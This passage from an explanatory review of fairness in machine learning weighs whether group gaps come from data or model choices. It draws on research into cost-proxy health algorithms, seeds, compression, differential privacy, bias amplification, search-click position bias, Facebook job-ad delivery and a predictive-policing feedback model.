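This curve is lowest where its derivative, 1.8(b − 1) + 0.2(b + 1), equals zero, which gives b = 0.8. The majority's error is then (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04, and the minority's is (−1 − 0.8)² = 3.24.

| Model | Slope | Majority's error | Minority's error | Average over all patients |
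|---|---|---|---|---|
| One line, records as they are | 0.8 | 0.04 | 3.24 | 0.36 |
| One line, groups balanced | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One line per group | +1 and −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Balancing the groups closes the gap, but it also flattens the line, which then predicts average severity for every patient regardless of the marker. Predictions improve for the minority but become 25 times worse for the majority, and they aren't useful for either group. Giving each group its own slope removes all the error without changing the records.

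Noise and variance are zero here, so the whole gap is model bias. This supports Hooker and Stinson, who reject the claim that a model is biased only when its data is. Balancing the records removed the gap even though nothing was wrong with them, so fixing a gap by changing the data is weak evidence that the data was at fault. The example is one of aggregation bias, the type on which Mehrabi and colleagues' loop and Suresh and Guttag's framework differ most.

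But the better model requires each patient's group as an input. If the clinic never recorded it, the best possible prediction from the marker alone, linear or not, would be 0.8x. The errors of 0.04 and 3.24 would then count as noise, and reducing them would require measuring a new variable. Whether these errors are a fault of the model or a gap in the data therefore depends on whether the clinic recorded the group.

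Separate models also need enough records. When Chen and colleagues trained one model per group in preliminary tests, errors rose in both groups because each model had less data. Suppose the minority's true slope were 0.9 instead of −1, and every outcome included random noise with a variance of 1. A shared line would have a slope of about 0.99, which would add only 0.0081 to the minority's error. A separate line would do better only with more than about 110 minority records, because with fewer, its slope would vary too much from sample to sample.

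### When cost stands in for need

Chen and colleagues leave biased labels out of their analysis. The outcome Y is whatever the model's builder chose to predict, so a model could have no noise, bias or variance and still predict the wrong thing.

This was the main problem in Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues' *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). American health systems use commercial software to choose patients for programmes with extra nursing and appointments. The researchers studied one such algorithm at a large hospital, using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The hospital automatically identified patients for enrolment if their risk scores exceeded the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8.

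The algorithm predicted health-care costs as a proxy for the need for care. Because Black patients had less access to care, less money was spent on them than on white patients with the same level of illness. In Obermeyer and colleagues' sample, Black patients averaged 1.9 active illnesses and $8,442 in annual costs, while white patients averaged 1.2 illnesses and $7,540. That is about $4,400 per illness for Black patients and $6,300 for white patients, although this rough comparison does not account for the severity of the illnesses.

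The researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients just above a cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients being swapped were equally ill. This would raise the share of Black patients among those who got extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

This can reasonably be called a data fault. Cost was a poor measure of need, and a worse one for Black patients than for white patients. This is measurement bias, on the data-to-algorithm arrow. Historical bias was also involved, because the difference in spending came from unequal access to care. A more flexible model would only have predicted the same costs more accurately.

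There is a stronger case that the bias came from a design choice, because someone decided that the algorithm should predict cost. Even accurate cost figures could lead to this result. The hospital also held diagnoses, laboratory results and vital signs, which the researchers used to measure health. The algorithm used insurance claims, so its developer may not have had all of this information, but other targets were conceivable. Need was itself a proxy for benefit, since health systems assumed that the sickest patients would benefit most from the programme.

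The cost records alone could not have shown which target to use. *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020), a comment on the case, recommends drawing a diagram of what causes what, such as how ethnicity affects access to care and how access affects cost. Several diagrams can fit the same data equally well. For example, low costs may mean good health or poor access, and the builder needs outside knowledge or an experiment to tell which. Diagnoses have a similar weakness, because people who rarely see a doctor receive fewer of them.

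The label is therefore a design choice when the builder has a reasonable alternative, even if the label's faults come from the data. The employer in the hiring example has fewer options, because it has performance ratings only for the people it hired. To get a better label, it would have to collect new information, for example by giving all applicants a work test and hiring some the managers would have rejected.

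## Experiments that change the model and keep the data fixed

Researchers can test whether a model contributes to unfairness by training several versions on the same records, changing one design choice at a time, and testing every version on the same people. If the gap between groups changes, the change must come from the model or its training, because the records stayed the same. Hooker relied partly on such experiments when she argued that models are not impartial.

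Write gap(D, M) for the difference between groups when a builder trains model M on dataset D. The experiment measures:

gap(D, M₂) − gap(D, M₁)

A nonzero result shows that the choice between M₁ and M₂ matters on dataset D, but not how much of the original gap came from the model or whether the same choice would matter on other data. *A survey on bias in machine learning research* (Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski, 2023) places most bias from model selection and training on the arrow from algorithm to user. The experiments therefore test that arrow, although they measure a model's output before any user acts on it.

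### Random seeds

Chance alone can change the gap. Most of these experiments use neural networks, models with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start at random values, and the computer goes through the records in random order over many passes, called epochs. A random seed is a number that fixes these random choices so that a builder can repeat a run exactly. Changing only the seed shows how much the gap varies by chance.

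*On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (Ganesh, Chang and colleagues, 2023) trained small networks on American census records to predict who had a high income. It measured the gap between men and women with average odds, the mean of the gaps in true-positive and false-positive rates. This gap varied widely between runs, while overall performance varied much less.

One experiment compared 50 runs that shared the order of the records with 50 runs that shared the starting weights, to find out which random choice mattered. When the order was the same, the fairness gaps rose and fell together during training, with an average correlation of 0.94. When only the starting weights were the same, the correlation was 0.04. Tests on employment records and photographs of faces had similar results.

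The order of the records matters because the most recent ones influence the weights most, and predictions for small groups are the least stable. High-earning women were the rarest combination of sex and income in the census data. The share whose prediction changed at least once late in training was almost twice as large for them as for any other combination. Ganesh and colleagues then trained finished models for one more epoch, with equal numbers of high-earning and low-earning women in the last batches. This narrowed the gap about as much as established methods for reducing bias, without adding or removing records, whereas a different order widened it.

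*An Empirical Investigation into Benchmarking Model Multiplicity for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) also found that seeds affected a minority group's accuracy in image classification more than training settings did. If a study trains each design only once, a difference caused by the seed can therefore look like an effect of the design. Repeating the training of a large language model is very expensive, but Ganesh and colleagues found that they could estimate the variation between runs of their small networks from a single run. The gaps at different epochs of that run had almost the same spread as the final gaps of 200 separate runs.

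### Compression

Compression makes a network smaller so that it can run on a phone or a cheap computer. Pruning sets many of the weights to zero, and quantization stores each weight less precisely, for example in 8 or 4 bits.

In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) trained networks to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labelled for sex and age. They trained 30 networks at each level of pruning to separate the effect of pruning from chance. Removing 95% of the weights lowered overall accuracy only from 94.7% to 93.4%, but the extra errors were spread unevenly across groups. The table converts the paper's relative changes into approximate error rates before and after pruning.

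| Group | All errors | Wrongly labelled blond (false positives) | Blond hair missed (false negatives) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 2.4% → 3.0% | 0.9% → 1.4% | 62.7% → 67.9% |
| Women | 7.2% → 8.9% | 4.1% → 4.4% | 19.1% → 26.8% |
| Younger people | 5.2% → 6.2% | 2.6% → 2.7% | 21.4% → 28.6% |
| Older people | 5.7% → 7.8% | 3.2% → 4.3% | 24.5% → 33.1% |

Hooker and colleagues highlight a 49.5% rise in the false-positive rate for men, compared with 6.3% for women. But men started from a much lower rate, so the gap between the sexes in false positives shrank slightly. The paper links the pattern to the rarity of blond men, who appear in 0.85% of the training pictures, while blond women appear in 14%. That explanation fits poorly because false positives involve people who aren't blond. Among blond people, pruning raised the error rate more for women than for men. The results for age are clearer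 evidence that compression can widen a gap, since older people lost more on all three measures and the gap in total errors nearly tripled.

Quantization to 8 bits changed the usual prediction for about 400 pictures, far fewer than the 3,229 for which removing 90% of the weights changed it. *Model Compression Techniques in Biometrics Applications* (2024) describes an experiment in which pruning again increased bias. Further training with distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate a larger one, removed part of the increase.

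Compressing a language model can increase or decrease its bias. In *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) compressed 10 models in five ways each and compared the 50 compressed versions' answers with the originals' on 13 tests of social bias. The models had between 0.5 and 14 billion weights, which is small by current standards. After correction for multiple comparisons, 11.4% of the overall bias scores changed significantly, and these were about as likely to improve as to worsen.

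On some tests, up to 21% of answers switched between biased and unbiased even though the average score did not change significantly. Answers the original model was uncertain about were 3 to 11 times more likely to change than confident ones, and answers changed four to six times as often in 4-bit versions as in 8-bit versions. Larger models were not consistently more stable. Bias worsened by up to 18.6% for some groups and improved by up to 14.1% for others. These are the extremes of many comparisons, so chance probably accounts for part of their size.

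*How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes more firmly that quantization harms fairness, at least in the text that models generate. When the researchers compared the probabilities of different answers, the effect was below 2%. Results on one test of selection-rate differences are also mixed. Across four models and seven forms of quantization, the difference grew in 19 of the 28 cases and shrank in 7. For one LLaMA model, it was 6.1 percentage points before compression and between 0.2 and 13.8 afterwards, depending on the method. The 2020 finding that compression affects groups unequally therefore holds for language models, but the claim that it consistently amplifies existing bias does not.

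### Training with differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can affect the result of training, so that nobody can easily recover the record from the model. A number called ε sets the limit, and a smaller ε means stricter privacy. The usual training method works in three steps:

1. For each record, the computer calculates a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change in weights that would reduce the model's error on that record.
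2. It shortens any gradient longer than a fixed limit S. This is called clipping.
3. It adds random noise to the sum of the gradients and updates the weights.

For a gradient g with length ‖g‖, clipping gives:

clipped g = g × min(1, S / ‖g‖)

If S is 1, clipping scales a gradient of length 3 to a third of its length and a gradient of length 12 to a twelfth. Records from a small group tend to have longer gradients because the model fits them less well, so clipping reduces their influence more. The added noise also obscures the combined gradient of a few records more easily than that of many records.

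Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, tested this on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They cut the training examples of the digit 8 from 5,851 to 500, left about 6,000 of each other digit, and trained networks on the same reduced dataset with and without privacy protection.

| Training | Accuracy on 2 (common) | Accuracy on 8 (rare) |
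|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99% | 97% |
| Private | 98% | 77% |

Clipping without noise gave 93% accuracy on the 8s, so most of the loss came from combining the two.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found the same pattern with data about people. A network that classified faces by gender learned from 29,500 pictures of lighter-skinned people and 500 of darker-skinned people, and private training lowered its accuracy more for darker-skinned people. Another model learned from 60,000 tweets in standard American English and 1,000 in African-American English, and its accuracy also fell more for the smaller group. Group size was not always decisive, though, since the private model trained on wildlife photographs recognised reptiles well even though they were fairly rare in the data.

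Later papers have studied the cause and limits of this effect. *SoftAdaClip* (2025) proposes shrinking gradients smoothly instead of cutting them off at a fixed length, on the hypothesis that unequal clipping produces the gaps. *Not All Minorities Are Equal* (2026) compared image generators trained with and without privacy protection to measure how much each group's images deteriorated. Images of under-represented groups sometimes deteriorated more, but not always, and the groups' share of the data did not fully explain the differences.

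The evidence on language models is less direct. In *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?*, Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu (2026) compared VaultGemma-1B with two ordinary models. They believe VaultGemma is the only publicly available language model pretrained entirely with differential privacy. Given pairs of sentences, it assigned the higher probability to the stereotyped one less often than the ordinary models did. This advantage did not carry over reliably to writing text, classifying people from census, court and credit records, or answering questions.

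However, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of privacy, because one of the ordinary models is from a newer family and the other has twice as many weights as VaultGemma. A lower stereotype score can also reflect a weaker model, since choosing between the sentences at random would score as perfectly neutral. Tenorio and colleagues therefore also used a score that combines neutrality with the ability to recognise a meaningful sentence. They cite a 2024 study in which adding privacy only during later training increased stereotyped outputs, so the timing may matter.

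### Architecture in face recognition

A network's architecture is the arrangement of its layers and the connections between them. *Rethinking Bias Mitigation* (Dooley, Dickerson and colleagues, 2022) compared 29 architectures for face recognition in 355 training runs, which also varied the loss function, the optimisation method and the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step. The runs used gender-balanced subsets of two photo collections, CelebA and VGGFace2.

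The task was to find another picture of the same person. For each picture, the researchers counted how many pictures of other people the network placed closer to it than a picture of the same person. They averaged this count, the rank, separately for men and women, and called the gap between the two averages *rank disparity*.

The most accurate networks were not reliably the fairest. Among networks with an error rate below 30%, the correlation between error and rank disparity was only 0.11 on CelebA and 0.29 on VGGFace2. Dooley and colleagues then automatically searched 729 architectures and many training settings for networks that were both accurate and fair. The table compares some of the results with standard designs.

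| Training pictures | Network | Error | Rank disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace2 | Found by the search | 3.66% | 0.23 |
| VGGFace2 | Dual Path Network | 3.56% | 0.27 |
| VGGFace2 | Swin | 5.47% | 0.38 |
| CelebA | Found by the search | 3.22% | 1.96 |
| CelebA | ArcFace | 11.30% | 4.60 |

On VGGFace2 the improvement over the best standard network was small, and the standard network made slightly fewer errors. The difference on CelebA looks much larger, but the paper elsewhere reports an error of 4.35% for ArcFace, so the baseline is uncertain. The search might also have picked networks that did well on the validation pictures by chance, so the researchers retrained the best ones with three seeds and tested them on separate pictures, where they still did well. These networks also had smaller gaps by race and age on other datasets, although the search had used only gender.

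Dooley and colleagues conclude that bias is inherent in the architectures. Their experiment supports a weaker claim, that some architectures produce larger gaps than others from the same pictures. Equal numbers of men and women don't guarantee that the pictures are equally difficult. For example, hair or make-up might vary more between pictures of the same woman than between pictures of the same man. They also cite a study in which untrained networks with random weights showed gaps similar to those of trained ones. The training data therefore can't be the only source of the gaps, but the test pictures could still be partly responsible.

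### Bias amplification

*Bias amplification* occurs when the gap between groups in a model's predictions is larger than the gap in its training data. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), which studies the automated scoring of English learners' work, defines it as:

amplification = gap in the predictions − gap in the data

A negative value means the model reduces the bias. In the hiring example, the gap in the data is 0.4. If the records contained only the applicants' sex, the most accurate rule would be to accept every man and reject every woman. This rule would match 70 of the 100 old decisions, but its gap would be 1, for an amplification of 0.6. Choosing at random within each sex at the old rates would keep the gap at 0.4 on average but match only 60 decisions. Training for accuracy therefore favors amplification when the features contain little information besides sex. If the features allowed the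 model to match every old decision, there would be no amplification.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, were the first to measure this in models that label pictures. For an activity or object o, they calculated women's share of the pictures:

b(o, woman) = pictures of o with a woman / pictures of o with a man or a woman

In imSitu, a dataset of pictures of activities, women appeared in 66% of the cooking pictures, but a trained model predicted a woman in 84% of the pictures it labelled as cooking. On average, existing skews grew by 5.0 percentage points for activities in imSitu and by 3.6 points for objects in COCO, a second picture dataset, though this amplification occurred for only 45.75% of the activities. Zhao and colleagues reduced amplification by 40.5% in imSitu and 47.5% in COCO without retraining the models, by adjusting their predictions so that the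 share of each sex stayed close to its share in the training data.

#### Corrections to the measure

Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, found three flaws in this measure. One was that it counted only groups that appeared with a label more often than an equal split would predict, so it could miss changes for other groups. Another was that it did not adjust for the size of each group. Men appeared in 56% of COCO's oven pictures, which counted as a male bias under this measure. But COCO had about 2.5 times as many men as women, so men were under-represented in pictures of ovens.

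The measure also combined two different errors. A model may wrongly predict cooking in a picture of a woman, or wrongly predict a woman in a picture of cooking. Wang and Russakovsky measured the two separately. Zhao and colleagues had found that keyboards became more strongly associated with men. Wang and Russakovsky traced this to the part of the model that predicted gender, and found that the model predicted keyboards too rarely, not too often, in pictures of men.

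The original COCO model labelled 75.6% of people as men, although the true share was 71.2%. When Wang and Russakovsky changed the decision threshold to match the true share, the old measure of amplification fell from 0.040 to 0.001. Nearly all of that measured amplification therefore depended on the threshold, which a builder can change without new data or retraining. Because the measure was flawed, the model may still have been biased despite the low score.

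#### Balanced pictures

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, asked whether amplification would disappear if each label appeared equally often with men and women. They trained one "attacker" model to guess the sex of the person in a picture from the picture's correct labels, and another to guess it from the outputs of the model being studied. A score of 50% means that the labels or outputs contain no information about sex. The researchers added random errors to the labels until the labels were only as accurate as the model, then measured amplification as the difference between the two attackers' scores.

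| Training pictures | Number | Sex guessed from correct labels | Sex guessed from outputs | Amplification (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, original | 22,826 | 67.7% | 70.5% | 9.9 |
| COCO, balanced | 6,156 | 53.2% | 63.2% | 10.4 |
| imSitu, original | 24,301 | 68.3% | 76.9% | 20.5 |
| imSitu, balanced | 14,684 | 54.0% | 74.8% | 21.6 |

Balancing removed most of the information about sex from the labels but left amplification about the same. Wang and colleagues suggest that pictures contain unlabelled features. For example, if children often appear in cooking pictures, a model may use them as a sign of cooking. Children appear with women more often than with men, so the model would predict cooking too often for women.

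The result is weaker than the amplification column implies. Balancing reduced how well the attacker could guess sex from the model's outputs, by 7 points for COCO and 2 for imSitu. The attacker also received the model's detailed scores but only yes-or-no versions of the correct labels, and the extra information in the scores could account for part of the measured amplification.

The measure of Zhao and colleagues and the 2021 replacement would both report zero on a balanced dataset, since they look for a skew between the labels. Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024), in *DPA*, combine the attacker method with the separation of the two directions. They also count an increase as more serious when the data had little bias to begin with:

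DPA = (model bias − data bias) / (model bias + data bias)

If bias rises from 0 to 0.05, the score is 1. If it rises from 0.90 to 0.95, the score is about 0.03.

#### Newer models

More recent experiments find amplification in diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias* (2025) trained networks of different depths on the same unequal mix of handwritten 6s and 9s. A shallow network generated the digits in roughly the original proportions, while deeper ones produced too many of the common digit. A shallow network with more weights behaved like the smaller shallow one, so the amplification came from depth, not size. *How I Met Your Bias* (2025) kept both the data and the trained model fixed and found that changing only the settings for generating images could also change the amount of bias.

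Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) explain a related effect mathematically in *When majority rules, minority loses*. They prove that when a majority is larger than a minority and its features vary more, standard training can first produce a model close to one that has learned only the majority's patterns. The model then needs a minimum amount of further training to learn the minority's patterns. A developer who stops training when average accuracy looks good could therefore leave the minority with a worse model than the same data allow.

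### Pretraining and fine-tuning

Developers train a language model in at least two stages. *Pretraining* teaches the model to predict text from a very large collection, and *fine-tuning* then adjusts it, often using a smaller set of instructions and good answers. Both stages use data, so an experiment that separates them shows the stage at which a bias arises, but not necessarily whether the data or the model caused it.

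Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, separated the effects of pretraining from those of fine-tuning. They fine-tuned two models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and on the other's, with three seeds for each combination. They measured 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from rational judgment. In a test of anchoring, for example, the model chooses what share of a budget to allocate, either directly or after being asked whether it would allocate more than 74%. The bias score is the difference between the two answers, scaled to lie between −1 and 1.

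The researchers then checked whether models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data. They used the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when members of a group resemble one another more than they resemble outsiders. Grouping by pretraining scored 0.104, grouping by instruction data 0.028 and random grouping 0.014. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned showed the same pattern.

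Pretraining therefore predicted a model's biases better than fine-tuning did, although 0.104 is a low score and the groups were loose. Fine-tuning also strongly affected the size of some biases. One of the 32 is belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. On one measure of it, both models scored close to zero before fine-tuning, but afterward T5 rose to 0.50 and OLMo fell to −0.32. After the swap, most versions of each model kept the direction of their original bias. Pretraining seems to have determined the direction of this bias, and fine-tuning seems to have made it stronger.

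This result doesn't settle whether data or design was responsible, because OLMo and T5 differ in both pretraining text and architecture. To separate the two, researchers would have to pretrain the same architecture on different texts and different architectures on the same text, which Itzhak and colleagues considered too expensive.

The 32 biases include stereotyping and favouritism towards one's own group, but the main analysis pools these with biases unrelated to social groups. Evidence on social bias alone is scarcer. Researchers have released sets of language models that differ in only one respect, such as 25 versions of BERT trained with different seeds. According to *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026), which calls for more study of how models change during training, research on gender bias has yet to build on such sets. It adds that practitioners still can't predict which changes to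 the training data would produce the behaviour they want.

### Differences already in the data

Someone who blames the data can reply that these model choices often only magnify an existing difference. The table shows how well this explanation fits the main results.

| Result | Difference in the training data | Does the reply fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Private training reduces accuracy on the digit 8 | Far fewer 8s than other digits | Yes |
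| The order of records changes the income gap | Few high-earning women | Yes |
| A model exaggerates the share of women who cook | Women in 66% of cooking pictures | Yes |
| Deeper image generators favour the common digit | An unequal mix of digits | Yes |
| Pruning increases errors more for older people | Some rare groups, but their link to this result is uncertain | Partly |
| Models trained on balanced pictures still reveal sex | Unlabelled features, such as children | Partly |
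| Architectures differ in their gap between men and women | Equal numbers of men and women, but perhaps not equally difficult pictures | Unproven |
| Quantized language models become more biased against some groups and less against others | No single skew identified | Poorly |

The balanced pictures fit only partly, because the suspected fault is in the data but counting the labels would not reveal it. Quantization fits worst, because bias decreased about as often as it increased. If quantization simply magnified an existing skew, bias should usually increase.

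*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) argues that language models also add biases of their own, such as a preference for model-written text over human-written text, which it considers unlikely to come from the training data. In the hiring example, this preference would count against applicants who wrote their own CVs. It would become a bias against a protected group only if that group used AI less often.

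Even where the reply fits, the data are not the only cause. In the digit experiment, a shortage of 8s led to an accuracy gap of 2 percentage points between the 2s and the 8s when training was not private. Private training with no shortage lowered accuracy on the 2s by only 1 point. The shortage and private training together produced a gap of 21 points. A builder could probably close most of that gap either by restoring the missing 8s or by training without the privacy protection.

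## What happens when people use the systems

People read a model's output and act on it, and many systems store those actions as new training data. These steps are the loop's other two arrows, from algorithm to user and from user to data. The evidence about them comes partly from observing people and partly from computer simulations. Because the simulations assume how people behave, they can show that a loop is possible, but only observation can show that it happens.

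### Clicks on search results

People click on a search result partly for its relevance and partly for its position, so researchers have reordered results to separate the two effects. Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, asked students at Cornell University to answer ten questions with Google while a camera tracked their eyes. For some students, a program swapped the first two results or reversed the order of the whole page, and none of them suspected it.

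Independent judges considered the second result more relevant than the first on 36 of the swapped pages. Students clicked only the first result on 10 of these pages and only the second on 7. On the 28 swapped pages where the judges considered the first result more relevant, students clicked only the first on 15 and only the second on 1. Both relevance and position therefore affected which results students clicked. This part of the study had usable eye recordings from only 16 people.

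Keane, O'Brien and Smyth (2008) found a similar mixture in *Are People Biased in Their Use of Search Engines?*, which tested 30 students in Dublin on an imitation of Google. Google's top result received 70% of first clicks in its usual place but 10% at the bottom of a reversed list. The tenth result's share rose from 2% to 41% when it moved to the top. Another 14 students, who were shown the same results in random order and asked to rank them, largely agreed with Google's ranking, so people could recognise the better results when they compared them all.

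Joachims and colleagues think the effect occurs because people trust the search engine's ranking, while Keane and colleagues lean towards the idea that people stop at the first result that seems good enough. Both explanations fit the search-engine loop that Mehrabi and colleagues describe. Keane and colleagues warn of the same loop, but their experiment did not feed clicks back into the ranking.

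A later study found that position had a weaker effect on clicks. *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, by Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski, reports a 2016 replication with 25 German students. The original 2007 study, *In Google we trust*, was by Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues, largely the same team that ran the Cornell experiment. Position still affected what the German students looked at more than relevance did, but relevance was the main influence on what they clicked. Their clicks would still favour the top of the page, because people can click only on results they have seen. All these studies used small groups of students and plain lists of links, so they are poor guides to the size of the effect on today's search pages.

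### Weighting clicks by the chance of being seen

If a search engine knows how likely people are to see each position, it can correct for position when it learns from clicks. The method, *inverse-propensity weighting*, divides each click by the chance that the user saw the result. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, use it to calculate a cost for any new ranking:

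cost = Σ (new rank of the clicked result) / (chance of being seen at its old rank)

The sum runs over all clicks, and a lower cost is better. Suppose 1,000 people make the same search. Everyone sees result A, which is first, but only a quarter see result B, which is fifth.

| | Result A | Result B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being seen | 1 | 0.25 |
| People who see it | 1,000 | 250 |
| Share of those people who click | 30% | 40% |
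| Clicks | 300 | 100 |
| Weighted clicks | 300 | 400 |

With unweighted clicks, multiplying each item's clicks by its position and adding the results gives 300 × 1 + 100 × 2 = 500 with A first and 700 with B first. A stays on top because that order has the lower total. With weighted clicks, the totals are 1,100 with A first and 1,000 with B first, so B moves to the top. This order is better because people who see B are more likely to click on it than people who see A are to click on A.

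To estimate the chances, Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel ran a week-long experiment on a live search engine for scientific articles. They swapped the top result with one from a random position among the first 21, then compared how often people clicked on the same result in each place. The lowest chance was about 0.12 times the chance at the top, so a click there would count about eight times as much as a click at the top. They then trained two rankers on the same 21 days of clicks, one with weights and one without, and mixed their results in the lists that users saw. The weighted ranker won on 95 queries, lost on 60 and tied on 102.

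With simulated clicks, extra data hardly improved the unweighted ranker, because its main source of error was position bias rather than a small sample. The weighted ranker kept improving with more data, but when clicks were few it could do worse than the unweighted one, because a handful of heavily weighted clicks could dominate the result. Capping the weights reduced this problem.

The correction also depends on knowing why people click. In its simplest form, it assumes that position affects only whether people see a result. If people also trust high-ranked results more, the builder has to model that separately. *Feature-Enhanced Network with Hybrid Debiasing Strategies for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2023) reports that when several methods used clicks from a real search engine to estimate the chance that people see each result, the estimates did not fall steadily down the page as expected.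 The paper suggests that fake clicks and the way results were presented may have interfered. It instead used fixed weights based on click rates, from 1 for the first result to 2.51 for the tenth. But people also click more on top results because those results are often better, so weights based on click rates alone may overcorrect.

Weighting can't help when the chance of being seen is zero, because calculating the weight would mean dividing by zero. In the hiring example, the recruiter filled every vacancy from the first screen and never saw the 13 men and 7 women on the second, so the employer has no information about what the recruiter would have thought of them.

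### Advertisements for jobs

Delivery systems determine who sees an advertisement before anyone can respond to it. In *Algorithmic Bias?*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) studied the advertisement for science and technology careers that Mehrabi and colleagues use as an example. It ran on Facebook in 191 countries and targeted both men and women over 18. The advertiser initially bid up to $0.20 per click in every country, then raised the limit in 29 countries where too few people had seen the advertisement.

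The table shows how often Facebook displayed it to each group.

| Age | Displays to men | Displays to women | Ratio of men to women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 746,719 | 649,590 | 1.15 |
| 25–34 | 662,996 | 495,996 | 1.34 |
| 35–44 | 412,457 | 283,596 | 1.45 |
| 45–54 | 307,701 | 224,809 | 1.37 |
| 55–64 | 209,608 | 176,454 | 1.19 |
| 65 and over | 192,317 | 153,470 | 1.25 |
| All | 2,531,798 | 1,983,915 | 1.28 |

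Lambrecht and Tucker considered several explanations. Women who saw the advertisement clicked on it more often than men did (0.167% against 0.131%). This is evidence against the explanation that Facebook's system, which favours advertisements people are likely to click on, had learned that women were less interested. Women also used Facebook at least as actively as men, so they were not harder to find there.

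The system might instead have learned from local prejudice. The gap was not significantly related to women's employment, schooling or legal equality in each country, but this test was fairly weak because the equality index covered only 42 countries and the analysis grouped countries without data with those that scored low.

The remaining explanation was that advertising to women cost more. Advertisers compete in an auction for each display, and Facebook's suggested bids were higher for women on average. An advertiser that bids the same amount for everyone will therefore lose more of the auctions for women. In the study, the advertiser paid almost exactly the same per click for both sexes, which fits this explanation because these prices come only from auctions it won. The evidence is indirect because Lambrecht and Tucker could not see the competing bids. They call their study a field test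 rather than an experiment because nobody randomised who saw the advertisement. They also found that similar campaigns on three other platforms reached more men.

Running separate campaigns for men and women was the obvious remedy, but when Lambrecht and Tucker tried it, Facebook rejected the advertisement because American law forbids aiming job advertisements at one sex.

The price of reaching women probably does not explain every gap between men and women in who sees job advertisements. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021) tested pairs of advertisements for the same kind of job at companies whose workforces differed in their share of women. Facebook showed an advertisement for drivers at Domino's to a higher proportion of men than one for drivers at Instacart, and Domino's workforce also had a higher proportion of men. LinkedIn showed no such skew for the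 pair. Both advertisements faced similar competition for women's attention, so price alone is an unlikely cause. Facebook's system may have learned the pattern from users' past behaviour, though an outside audit cannot confirm this.

Regulators have begun to treat skewed delivery as discrimination. In February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Facebook had mainly shown ads for "typically female professions" to women. It held that Meta, Facebook's owner, should have monitored and adjusted the algorithm, according to *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* (Dotto, 2025). Tests by the campaign group Global Witness were enough to establish a presumption of indirect discrimination, according to the law firm Prakken d'Oliveira's page *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in*. France's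 Defender of Rights reached a similar conclusion that October and gave Meta three months to report on its remedies, according to LexisNexis. Meta disagreed with the French ruling.

### A model of police patrols

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) uses a mathematical model to show how a system's decisions can distort its later data. Police forces have used software such as PredPol to predict where crime will happen, based on records of past incidents. Officers go to the predicted places, and the crimes they discover there enter the records used for the next prediction.

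The model reduces this to one officer, two areas and an urn of coloured balls. Red balls stand for recorded crimes in area A and black balls for recorded crimes in area B. Each day has three steps:

1. Draw a ball at random and send the officer to the area of its colour.
2. Put the ball back.
3. If the officer discovers a crime, add another ball of the same colour.

The basic model assumes, in the software's favor, that the officer discovers crime at each area's true rate. It also assumes that crimes enter the records only if the officer discovers them, and that the software uses only the counts.

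If both areas have the same crime rate, the officer should spend half the time in each. In the urn model, the share of time spent in each area settles in the long run, but its final value depends on the starting balls and on chance. With one ball of each colour at the start, every share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. The officer can never learn from the records that the two crime rates are the same.

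Now suppose that the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. If n_A and n_B are the numbers of balls, the chance that the next ball added is for A is:

P(next ball is for A) = 0.10 n_A / (0.10 n_A + 0.11 n_B)

With 50 balls of each colour, the chance that the next ball added is for A is 47.6%, which is also A's true share of the crime. Once A's share of the balls has fallen to 47.6%, the officer visits A less often, so the chance drops to 45.2%. A's share keeps falling, and Ensign and colleagues prove that the officer will eventually go only to B.

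The drift can be very slow. If the urn starts with 50 balls of each colour and follows its average path, A's share falls to a quarter only after the records contain about 12 million crimes. The drift is faster if the crime rates differ more or if the software trains only on recent records, as PredPol does.

#### Oakland in simulation

Ensign and colleagues also ran simulations with figures from Oakland, California. They started the urn with police records from two areas and estimated the true rates from surveys of drug use. The area with the higher estimated rate should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but its share moved towards 100% over 1,000 simulated days. In a simulation with PredPol's own algorithm, patrol shares fluctuated widely between runs and did not settle on the correct rates.

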